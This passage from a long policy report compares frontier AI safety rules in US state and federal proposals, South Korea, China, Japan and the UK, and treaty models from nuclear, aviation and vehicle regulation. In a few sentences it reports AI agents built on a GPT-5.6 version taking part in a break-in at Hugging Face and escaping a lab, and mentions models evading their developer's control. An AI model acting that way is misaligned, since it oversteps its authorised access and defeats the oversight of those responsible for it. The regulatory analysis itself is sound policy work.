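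A company can also change the plan, since neither state law prohibits it. If the company expects a new model to exceed one of the plan's thresholds, it can raise the threshold first and publish its reasons within 30 days. The risk of embarrassment may deter it, since employees, rivals and reporters read these documents.

Neither law requires anyone outside the company to test a model. California's law requires each large developer to describe its approach to using third parties, but a company could apparently answer that it rarely uses them. Developers also do not need permission from either state to release a model.

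Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent testing. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the state's Senate passed a provision in July requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of a large economic development bill, and the state's House of Representatives passed a version without it. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. The bill will lapse if the chambers do not agree on a version and pass it by 5 January 2027.

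### The White House's voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies concluded a voluntary safety accord, and on 3 December they agreed on deadlines for carrying it out. The nearest deadline, 31 December, is for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article for the newsletter Transformer, attributes this deadline to a White House body called the SI Force.

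On auditing, the accord goes further than California's SB 53, which does not require an auditor. But the accord has no penalties, so a court could not punish a company for failing to hire one by December 31. State law may give the promise a little force, because if a large developer falsely told the public that an auditor had approved its handling of catastrophic risk, California could treat this as a materially false statement under SB 53.

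The federal government also influences releases by making requests of developers. In the summer of 2026, officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, and the company agreed. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this episode made government approval of frontier releases an established practice.

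If so, it is a licensing system without a licensing law. Its advantages are that the government can act quickly and use classified information about threats. But no statute sets out what a company must show to get a model approved, how long officials may take, or how the company can appeal. Approving a public launch also does little to control a company's internal tests. Agents built on a version of GPT-5.6 took part in the Hugging Face break-in the same month the government cleared the model for general release.

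Many campaigners do not think voluntary arrangements are enough. On 16 September, before the accord, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories argue that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also wanted mandatory independent audits and examination of models before companies use them internally.

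### The bills before Congress

The main House bill began as a bipartisan project. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, and in July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

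The July text, summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), divides developers into tiers. Each tier must meet its own duties and those of the tiers below it. Private "independent verification organisations" would examine the companies' work, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether these organisations remained independent of the AI industry. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the verifiers would need a licence and the emergency orders could also restrict a model used only inside the company. Such an order could have stopped OpenAI's tests if the risk had met the standard and officials had known about it in time.

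Two stronger proposals followed. On 2 December, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the same week. According to Hashim and colleagues, both bills and the revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. A separate bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board.

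Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that, under the draft, the government would have to prove its case in court before blocking a model, and that Anthropic plans to rewrite the passage on state law because it was "not precise enough".

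| Proposal | Who tests? | Does a model need a licence? | Who can block a model, and on what showing? | What happens to state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No | The government, if the model is dangerous; the July text required an imminent catastrophic risk | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | No, but it must meet federal safety standards | The Commerce Secretary, if a release seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders for serious and immediate danger | Stronger state laws survive |
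| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, before release | The government, by withholding approval | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the companies may pay | No | The government, by showing a court an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal law overrides some state laws |

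The proposals differ most in who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act's licensing system keeps a model off the market until its developer has satisfied the regulator, whereas Anthropic's draft lets a model go on sale unless the government proves that it is dangerous. A lack of evidence therefore favours the company under Anthropic's draft, which is a significant advantage because the company knows far more about the model than any official does. The draft reduces this imbalance somewhat by requiring evaluators who find an imminent risk to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. This requirement covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has evaded its developer's control.

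The case for a high threshold is that blocking a product can cost its maker billions of dollars, and that officials might use a loosely defined power to favour one company or punish another. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's proposals "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The second claim is plausible, because the government currently gets companies to delay launches by asking them, and a company might feel freer to refuse if a statute allowed a block only when catastrophe was imminent. Much would depend on whether the final text preserved the government's other powers.

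The draft SAFE AI Act is in several respects the most demanding of the proposals. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No state has anything comparable. The act would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to outsiders.

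The bill's weak point is timing, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the delayed measures would apply from about September 2028. AI companies may release several generations of models in that time, but a new regulator does need time to hire evaluators and write standards, as the EU's delays have shown.

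Negotiators on another bill under discussion in the Senate wanted to impose a broader standard, a "duty of care", on AI companies, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This duty would apply whatever a company had promised, so it would fill the main gap in the California and New York laws. The September draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

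None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it has not passed. Democrats will then control both houses, but any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### One federal rule or many state laws?

Supporters of a federal law have been most divided over preemption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that interfere with that goal. But a president cannot repeal a state statute by order,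 and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

Rep. Jay Obernolte has made the main case in Congress for a single national rule. In his office's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, he says regulation must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and the release presents a uniform standard as the way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. A company that trains one model for the whole country can't easily build a different version for each state, so it may end up following the strictest state's rule everywhere. The federal government also has classified intelligence on weapons and hackers that a state emergency office lacks.

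California accepts part of this argument. SB 53 overrides new local ordinances on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so Los Angeles and San Francisco cannot each write their own. It also lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Companies would then avoid filing twice without Congress having to abolish the state's rule.

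The patchwork of state laws on frontier models is so far quite small. New York copied most of California's statute, and a company that reports a safety incident within 72 hours will usually meet both states' deadlines. Compliance would become harder if Massachusetts and other states added conflicting testing requirements. It is already harder for companies subject to state laws on privacy, hiring or children's use of chatbots, but those laws address different harms.

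Opponents of preemption mostly object to what the country would get in return. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner that the Great American AI Act "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants the states to keep leading. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed up to that point, but concluded that its "sweeping" preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

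The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the sponsors narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal bill covered, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This change gained the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the earlier text, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI still objected to the preemption, and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

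According to the LessWrong post, even the narrower July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier developers. If Congress had passed it that month, Massachusetts probably could not have gone on to require independent testing. The federal verifiers might have made a state requirement unnecessary, but only if the new regulator worked well, and no state could have stepped in if it did not.

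By December the three main bills had all dropped preemption of stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Dropping preemption may make a bill harder to pass, because many companies and Republicans mainly want a single national rule from Congress. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three bills.

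## What do South Korea, China, Japan and the United Kingdom require?

South Korea has a general AI statute with enforceable duties, and Japan has one without penalties. China regulates particular kinds of online service. The United Kingdom relies mostly on laws that predate AI and a recent statute on self-driving cars. The hospital's triage tool would probably fall outside most AI-specific rules in all four countries, for different reasons.

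### South Korea's list and what it requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A system counts as high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and also operates in a listed field. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives ten fields, and the government can add more by decree:

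- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- health care services and medical devices
- transport
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- decisions that strongly affect someone's rights or obligations, such as hiring and lending
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils up to secondary school

The list is close to the EU's, but the Korean Act bans no uses outright. A company must check before launch whether its product is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide. If the product is high-impact, Article 34 requires five things, which Park (2026) translates in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* as a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, a plan for protecting users, human oversight, and documents proving the company did all this. The explanation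 must cover the result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, but only "to the extent technically feasible".

The company must also tell users in advance that the product uses AI, and it must "endeavour" to assess the product's effect on people's basic rights. A company that skips the rights assessment faces no order or fine, but it may have a commercial reason to do one, since public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

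### How the ministry narrowed the Act

The Act's text covers a great deal of Korean business, but the ministry's guidelines, published the day it took effect, cover much less. In several fields they include only fully automated systems, such as hiring software that makes decisions without a person. In health care they cover services in which clinicians cannot actively intervene, and medical devices in the highest risk class. The ministry said that few systems currently qualify, apart from self-driving cars that need no human driver in at least some conditions.

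The guidelines also changed who owes the duties. The Act places them on "AI business operators", a term that includes companies offering products or services "by use of" AI. The ministry reads this as developers and resellers, although many readers had taken it to mean deployers. It treats an organisation that uses AI in its own work as a "user", which the Act protects. Under this reading, a company that buys recruitment software is a protected user, and the Act gives almost no protection to the applicants the company rejects.

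Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks this is a mistake. He compares AI law to environmental law, which protects everyone a dangerous product may harm, not just its buyers. He also argues that developers cannot carry out duties such as monitoring a system in a hospital they never visit. He adds that the guidelines do not bind the courts, and that the statute's wording fits deployers better than developers. A judge could therefore restore the duties that the ministry removed. Park has campaigned for years to amend the Act and helped draft a proposal to amend it, but his account of the guidelines is based on their text.

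At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications could say it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under South Korea's AI Basic Act (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Applicants might never learn that software had assessed them, which would make it hard to challenge the result. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but she did not say that it was correct.

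The triage tool would probably not be high-impact under the guidelines because a nurse can overrule it, even though she may rarely do so on a crowded night. Kang raised the same problem for lending and hiring, where staff make the final decision but may rely heavily on the software's score. If the tool is also a digital medical product, the Act's enforcement decree exempts it from some or all of the Article 34 duties, provided it meets the medical rules. In either case, the protected user is the hospital rather than the man with the failing heart.

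### The compute threshold

Article 32 creates a separate duty for the most powerful systems. It applies to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations (the same figure as in California's law), use state-of-the-art technology, and could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. California relies more on publication, so Korean officials may receive information that is not available to customers in Korea. The article itself sets no deadline for reporting an accident.

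When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached the threshold, but a few American models were estimated to exceed it. Much of the duty's effect therefore depends on enforcing it against foreign companies. A foreign operator without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or at least a million daily Korean users.

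### Small fines, mostly on hold

The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), or 0.003% of a year's revenue for a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists four grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order, and refusing an inspection. Lacking a risk management plan is not one of them, so the ministry would apparently have to order a company to write a plan and could fine it only if it disobeyed. The ministry can also suspend a dangerous service, which is a much stronger threat than the fine.

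The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for a grace period of at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. Before the Act took effect, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted ministry documents that sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That description is a little too strong given the exception for serious harm, but in most cases nobody will check a company's evidence until such harm has occurred.

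The grace period is due to end in January 2027. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, has asked the government to extend it, as 김 (2026) reports in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*. The federation argues that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria are unsettled. This argument has some support, since the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duty, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Still, unclear definitions are a better reason to delay fines for misclassifying a product than fines for refusing an inspection.

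Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) summarises them. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make operators set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This rule is aimed at the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

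The government's own plans are more modest. On 6 November its National AI Strategy Committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties more than add to them, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee made an exception for misuse that actually endangers life or basic rights and existing law can't handle. It also wants a separate law for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover.

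### China regulates services offered to the public

China has no general AI statute. Park lists four sets of rules, each for a particular technology or type of service: recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), "deep synthesis" such as face-swapping (January 2023), generative AI (August 2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on all four.

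China's heaviest duties apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company offering such a service, such as a chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. This is formally only a filing, but in practice officials have required companies to complete it before launching a generative AI service to the public. It therefore works somewhat like a licence, which neither South Korea nor California requires.

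China's assessment is unusually concrete. In a technical document issued in February 2024, TC260-003, the national cybersecurity standards committee told companies to test a model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions and to get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. Most of the 31 risks it lists concern content, including political content, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. The list also covers inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical information. Officials can easily check a pass rate, but a model that gives acceptable answers can still be dangerous when it takes actions, such as running code on someone else's computer.

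After launch, a generative AI provider in China that finds illegal content must stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Under the 2025 labelling rules, providers must put visible labels on synthetic content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a fairly serious incident and most other network operators four hours. These limits are far shorter than Europe's or California's. But the rules cover damage to networks, systems and data, so they would be hard to apply to a bad ranking from a triage tool that was working normally.

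The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it creates no new duties for companies. The same amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The fine for breaking the rules on recommendation algorithms is at most 100,000 yuan, though regulators can also suspend a service, which would cost a large company far more.

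China's generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A triage tool inside a Chinese hospital would probably fall outside the rules, leaving it to medical device and health care law. The exemption would also seem to cover a research model in a company's internal tests, though perhaps not once the model had attacked someone else's network.

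### Japan relies on cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act (Law No. 53 of 2025), fully in force since 1 September 2025, is mainly meant to help the country develop and use AI. Businesses that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures, and Article 16 directs the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to respond with guidance, advice and information. The Act contains no fines, no list of high-risk uses and no approval procedure. Park calls this a "soft law" approach.

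The argument for Japan's reliance on guidance is that guidance can change as fast as the technology, and that companies may be more open with an official who cannot punish them. A company whose AI breaks Japan's laws on personal data or medical devices can still face penalties under those laws.

Japan's AI Promotion Act requires companies to cooperate with the government but sets no consequence for refusing. If OpenAI's agents had escaped from a laboratory in Tokyo, the government could have asked for the records and issued advice, but the Act would not have let it compel an answer. If a Japanese hospital's triage tool ranked a dying man last, the Act would let officials study the case and advise the hospital. Any enforceable duty to the patient would have to come from medical device law or ordinary negligence law.

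### The United Kingdom's general duty

The British government rejected a general AI law in a 2023 white paper, which Park quotes: "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." Existing regulators would instead apply existing law to AI in their own fields. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models but has not enacted them. In March 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill to create a dedicated AI authority, but few such bills become law without government support. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by agreement with the companies.

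Existing UK law already applies to AI used at work. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty covers equipment, systems of work, training and supervision. If a warehouse uses software to set the pace of work and that pace injures workers' backs, the employer is responsible, as it would be if a badly designed conveyor belt injured them. The Health and Safety Executive, the main regulator, expects employers to assess the risks of AI that affects safety at work.

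Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards non-employees whom the business may put at risk, such as patients. In 2018 a court fined Southern Health NHS Foundation Trust £2 million under this section over the deaths of two patients. Neither death involved AI, but the duty applies regardless of the technology.

Under the 1974 Act, exposing people to a risk is an offence, so a prosecutor does not have to wait for an injury. Once the prosecutor has shown the risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, which is hard without records of testing or monitoring. The phrase "reasonably practicable" is the origin of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the standard that many safety cases use. Courts can impose unlimited fines, and individuals can go to prison for up to two years.

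A British hospital would therefore owe a duty to the man in the waiting room from the day it switched the triage tool on. On the wording of section 3, the tool's provider might also owe him a duty if it runs its business in Britain, since that business includes supplying and maintaining the software. Under South Korea's guidelines, neither would owe him a duty. In England, though, the Care Quality Commission usually leads on patient safety, under its own regulations, and a regulator has to learn of a risk before it can act. The 1974 Act does not require the hospital to send anyone evidence about the tool before using it. The Act also does not help someone who is wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software, because the harm is not to health or safety.

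### Permission for self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does require evidence in advance, but only for self-driving vehicles. A company must apply to the government for authorisation before a car legally counts as self-driving, and the car must be able to drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Ministers judge safety against a statement of principles, which under the Act must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

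A company known as the authorised self-driving entity then takes responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the car drives itself. Authorities can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. Technical approval of the vehicle, partly under UN vehicle regulations, is a separate step.

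Of the British rules described here, these come closest to an assurance regime. They suit cars partly because the law already had a standard for human drivers. Parliament could write similar rules for triage software, with an experienced nurse as the comparison, but someone would first have to measure how often experienced nurses put patients in the wrong order. Even for cars, the scheme has taken years to build. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

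## What do treaties oblige states to do, and how does that reach a company?

A treaty is an agreement between states and generally binds only them, but it can still determine what a company has to do. For example, a carmaker that wants to sell a self-driving car in Britain has to meet UN vehicle regulations because the British government has agreed to apply them.

A state's treaty duty can become a company's duty in four ways, which often work together:

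- The state passes a law. It promises other states that it will license reactors, for example, and then requires reactor operators to hold a licence.
- The rule applies directly. In the United States and many other countries, passengers can sue an airline under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which makes airlines liable for deaths and injuries in accidents on board. EU regulations such as the AI Act, which the EU adopts under its founding treaties, also bind companies without a national statute.
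- An international body writes technical annexes. States agree on the general duties once, and the body can then add or change detailed standards without a new treaty.
- The state makes compliance a condition of market access, so a foreign company has to meet the agreed standard if it wants to sell there.

### Nuclear power: general promises and peer review

Governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It has been in force since 1996 and covers civil nuclear power stations on land. Article 7 requires each state to have safety regulations, inspections and a licensing system, and to prohibit anyone from running a reactor without a licence. Article 8 requires the state to have a regulator with enough authority, expertise and money, and to ensure an "effective separation" between it and any body that promotes nuclear energy. Article 9 requires the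 state to ensure that the licence holder has the main responsibility for safety.

Article 14 of the Convention requires the state to ensure that comprehensive safety assessments are carried out before a plant is built, before it starts up, and throughout its life. The assessments must be documented, kept up to date with operating experience, and reviewed under the regulator's authority. A British reactor operator can comply without consulting the Convention, because it needs a licence under British law and the licence conditions require a safety case.

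The other states check compliance by peer review. At least every three years, each state reports on what it has done, the others send written questions, and officials discuss the answers in closed meetings. The Convention provides for no inspections, fines or compulsory court proceedings. States that disagree about what the Convention means must consult each other.

Japan's experience shows how little the Convention's review meetings can achieve. Japan joined early, yet until 2012 its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Other governments could ask about this at the meetings but could not make Japan change it. Japan created an independent regulator only after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention to set stricter design goals for reactors, including upgrades to old ones where practicable. The United States and others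 resisted, and in 2015 the parties adopted a declaration with no legal force instead.

Still, a convention of this kind for AI would require some governments to do more than they do now. The United States has no federal regulator that licenses or inspects frontier developers, and Article 7 would be hard to satisfy without one. Governments may be more willing to sign a treaty that lets them write their own technical rules.

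### Aviation: audits and closed airports

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. In Article 37, states agree to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards for them to follow. ICAO's governing council can add to these standards by a two-thirds vote, and the additions take effect unless a majority of states object. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard may depart from it, but must notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO tells the other states.

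One standard requires airlines to have a safety management system, which is a documented process for finding and controlling hazards. Each state writes this requirement into its own law, and its aviation authority checks an airline's system when deciding whether the airline may carry passengers.

Since 1999 ICAO has also run mandatory audits of the national authorities. In early 2015 its auditors found that Thailand's authority was certifying airlines without adequate checks. ICAO publicly listed the country as a significant safety concern that June. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand replaced the authority and required its international airlines to be certified again. Several airlines that had not passed by September 2017 had to stop flying abroad. ICAO removed the listing the following month.

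Other governments imposed these restrictions, not ICAO, which cannot fine a country. They could do so because Article 33 obliges them to recognise a foreign certificate only if the standards behind it meet ICAO's minimum. Thai airlines lost business because of their regulator's failings, which gave them a reason to want a better regulator. The EU uses similar leverage when it bans all the airlines of a country whose aviation authority it does not trust.

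This would be harder to copy for AI. A government can refuse to let an aircraft land, but a developer can reach customers over the internet or publish a model for anyone to download. A government could more easily control domestic purchases, for instance by banning hospitals from buying triage tools from countries with inadequate regulators.

### Self-driving cars: a safety case as the price of entry

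The 1958 UN vehicle agreement is the closest existing model for regulating AI, since it now has a draft regulation on automated driving systems. The draft covers systems that do all the driving under defined conditions, including those that may hand control back to a person, but not driver assistance such as lane keeping.

The regulation is not yet in force. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that governments adopted it on 24 June 2026 in a unanimous vote, with more than half of the agreement's 62 parties taking part. But a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls the text a draft and gives every party six months to object. If more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13) object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it will take effect at the end of January 2027 for every party that has not opted out. Because a party that does not respond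 is treated as consenting, the regulation can bind dozens of states within about seven months of the vote.

A manufacturer must run a regularly audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. It must also write a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the case must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that the driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and public roads. An approval authority reviews it and audits whether the manufacturer has considered all reasonably foreseeable situations. After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor how its cars perform and report significant safety events. The cars must also record safety data, which helps investigators after a crash.

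If the authority is satisfied, it grants an approval, and the other countries that apply the regulation must accept it without repeating the assessment. A carmaker without an approval cannot sell the system in those countries. Because the United States is not a party to the agreement, a company based there will not have to follow the regulation at home, but it will have to do so to sell the system in much of the rest of the world. The EU, for example, builds UN vehicle regulations into its own approval system, as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). EU law already requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that their systems are free of unreasonable risk.

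Mutual recognition gives a manufacturer a reason to apply to a less demanding authority, because the rules leave room for one authority to accept a safety argument that another would reject. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told a UN meeting in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An amendment to the draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let each manufacturer choose how to define a competent and careful driver, provided it explains its choice. A country can ban dangerous cars that differ from the approved type, but this does not help if the type should never have been approved. Governments have set up workshops to compare how they apply the rules, which may reduce the differences.

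Many newer cars make decisions that are hard to explain, a problem they share with other AI systems. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan described systems in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Japan warned that it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour, or to find the root cause of an accident. It wants governments to consider special requirements for these systems. Both the safety case and the monitoring will be weaker if nobody can explain the car's decisions.

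### The same rules with less force

On the same day in June, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added an identical set of rules to a separate agreement from 1998. This agreement doesn't include mutual recognition, and its rules work as templates. The American road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that each party is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot.

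China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's representative told a UN meeting that the standard was based on the draft UN text but had more detailed provisions. The United States is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and will take comments on the topics until July 2027. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the UN text into binding regulations. It points out that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, while the UN text leaves much to the safety case.

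So a carmaker in Shanghai and one in Detroit will face quite different duties, although the Chinese and US governments voted for the same text. An AI treaty that works like the 1998 agreement could have the same result.

The 1958 agreement has more force because most of its members already prohibited the sale of cars without official approval. The new regulation only had to specify what existing authorities should require, but drafting it still took about seven years. Frontier models mostly have no approval step, so governments would have to create one before they could recognise each other's approvals. Mutual recognition would be easier for medical triage software because many countries already approve medical devices.

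### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is meant to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but is not in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May.

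The Convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, the Convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

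Article 9 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each state to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for harm that AI does to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 12 requires states to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems. These measures may include quality and security requirements.

Article 16 requires states to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. These measures must take account of how severe and how likely the harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and after significant changes. States must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Article 16 does not require a safety case, because nobody has to argue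 to a regulator that a system is safe enough. But a state that took it seriously would make companies gather most of the evidence that a safety case needs.

Article 3 determines how far these duties reach. A state must apply the whole Convention to its public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it must "address" the risks, either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway has chosen to apply the Convention's obligations, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

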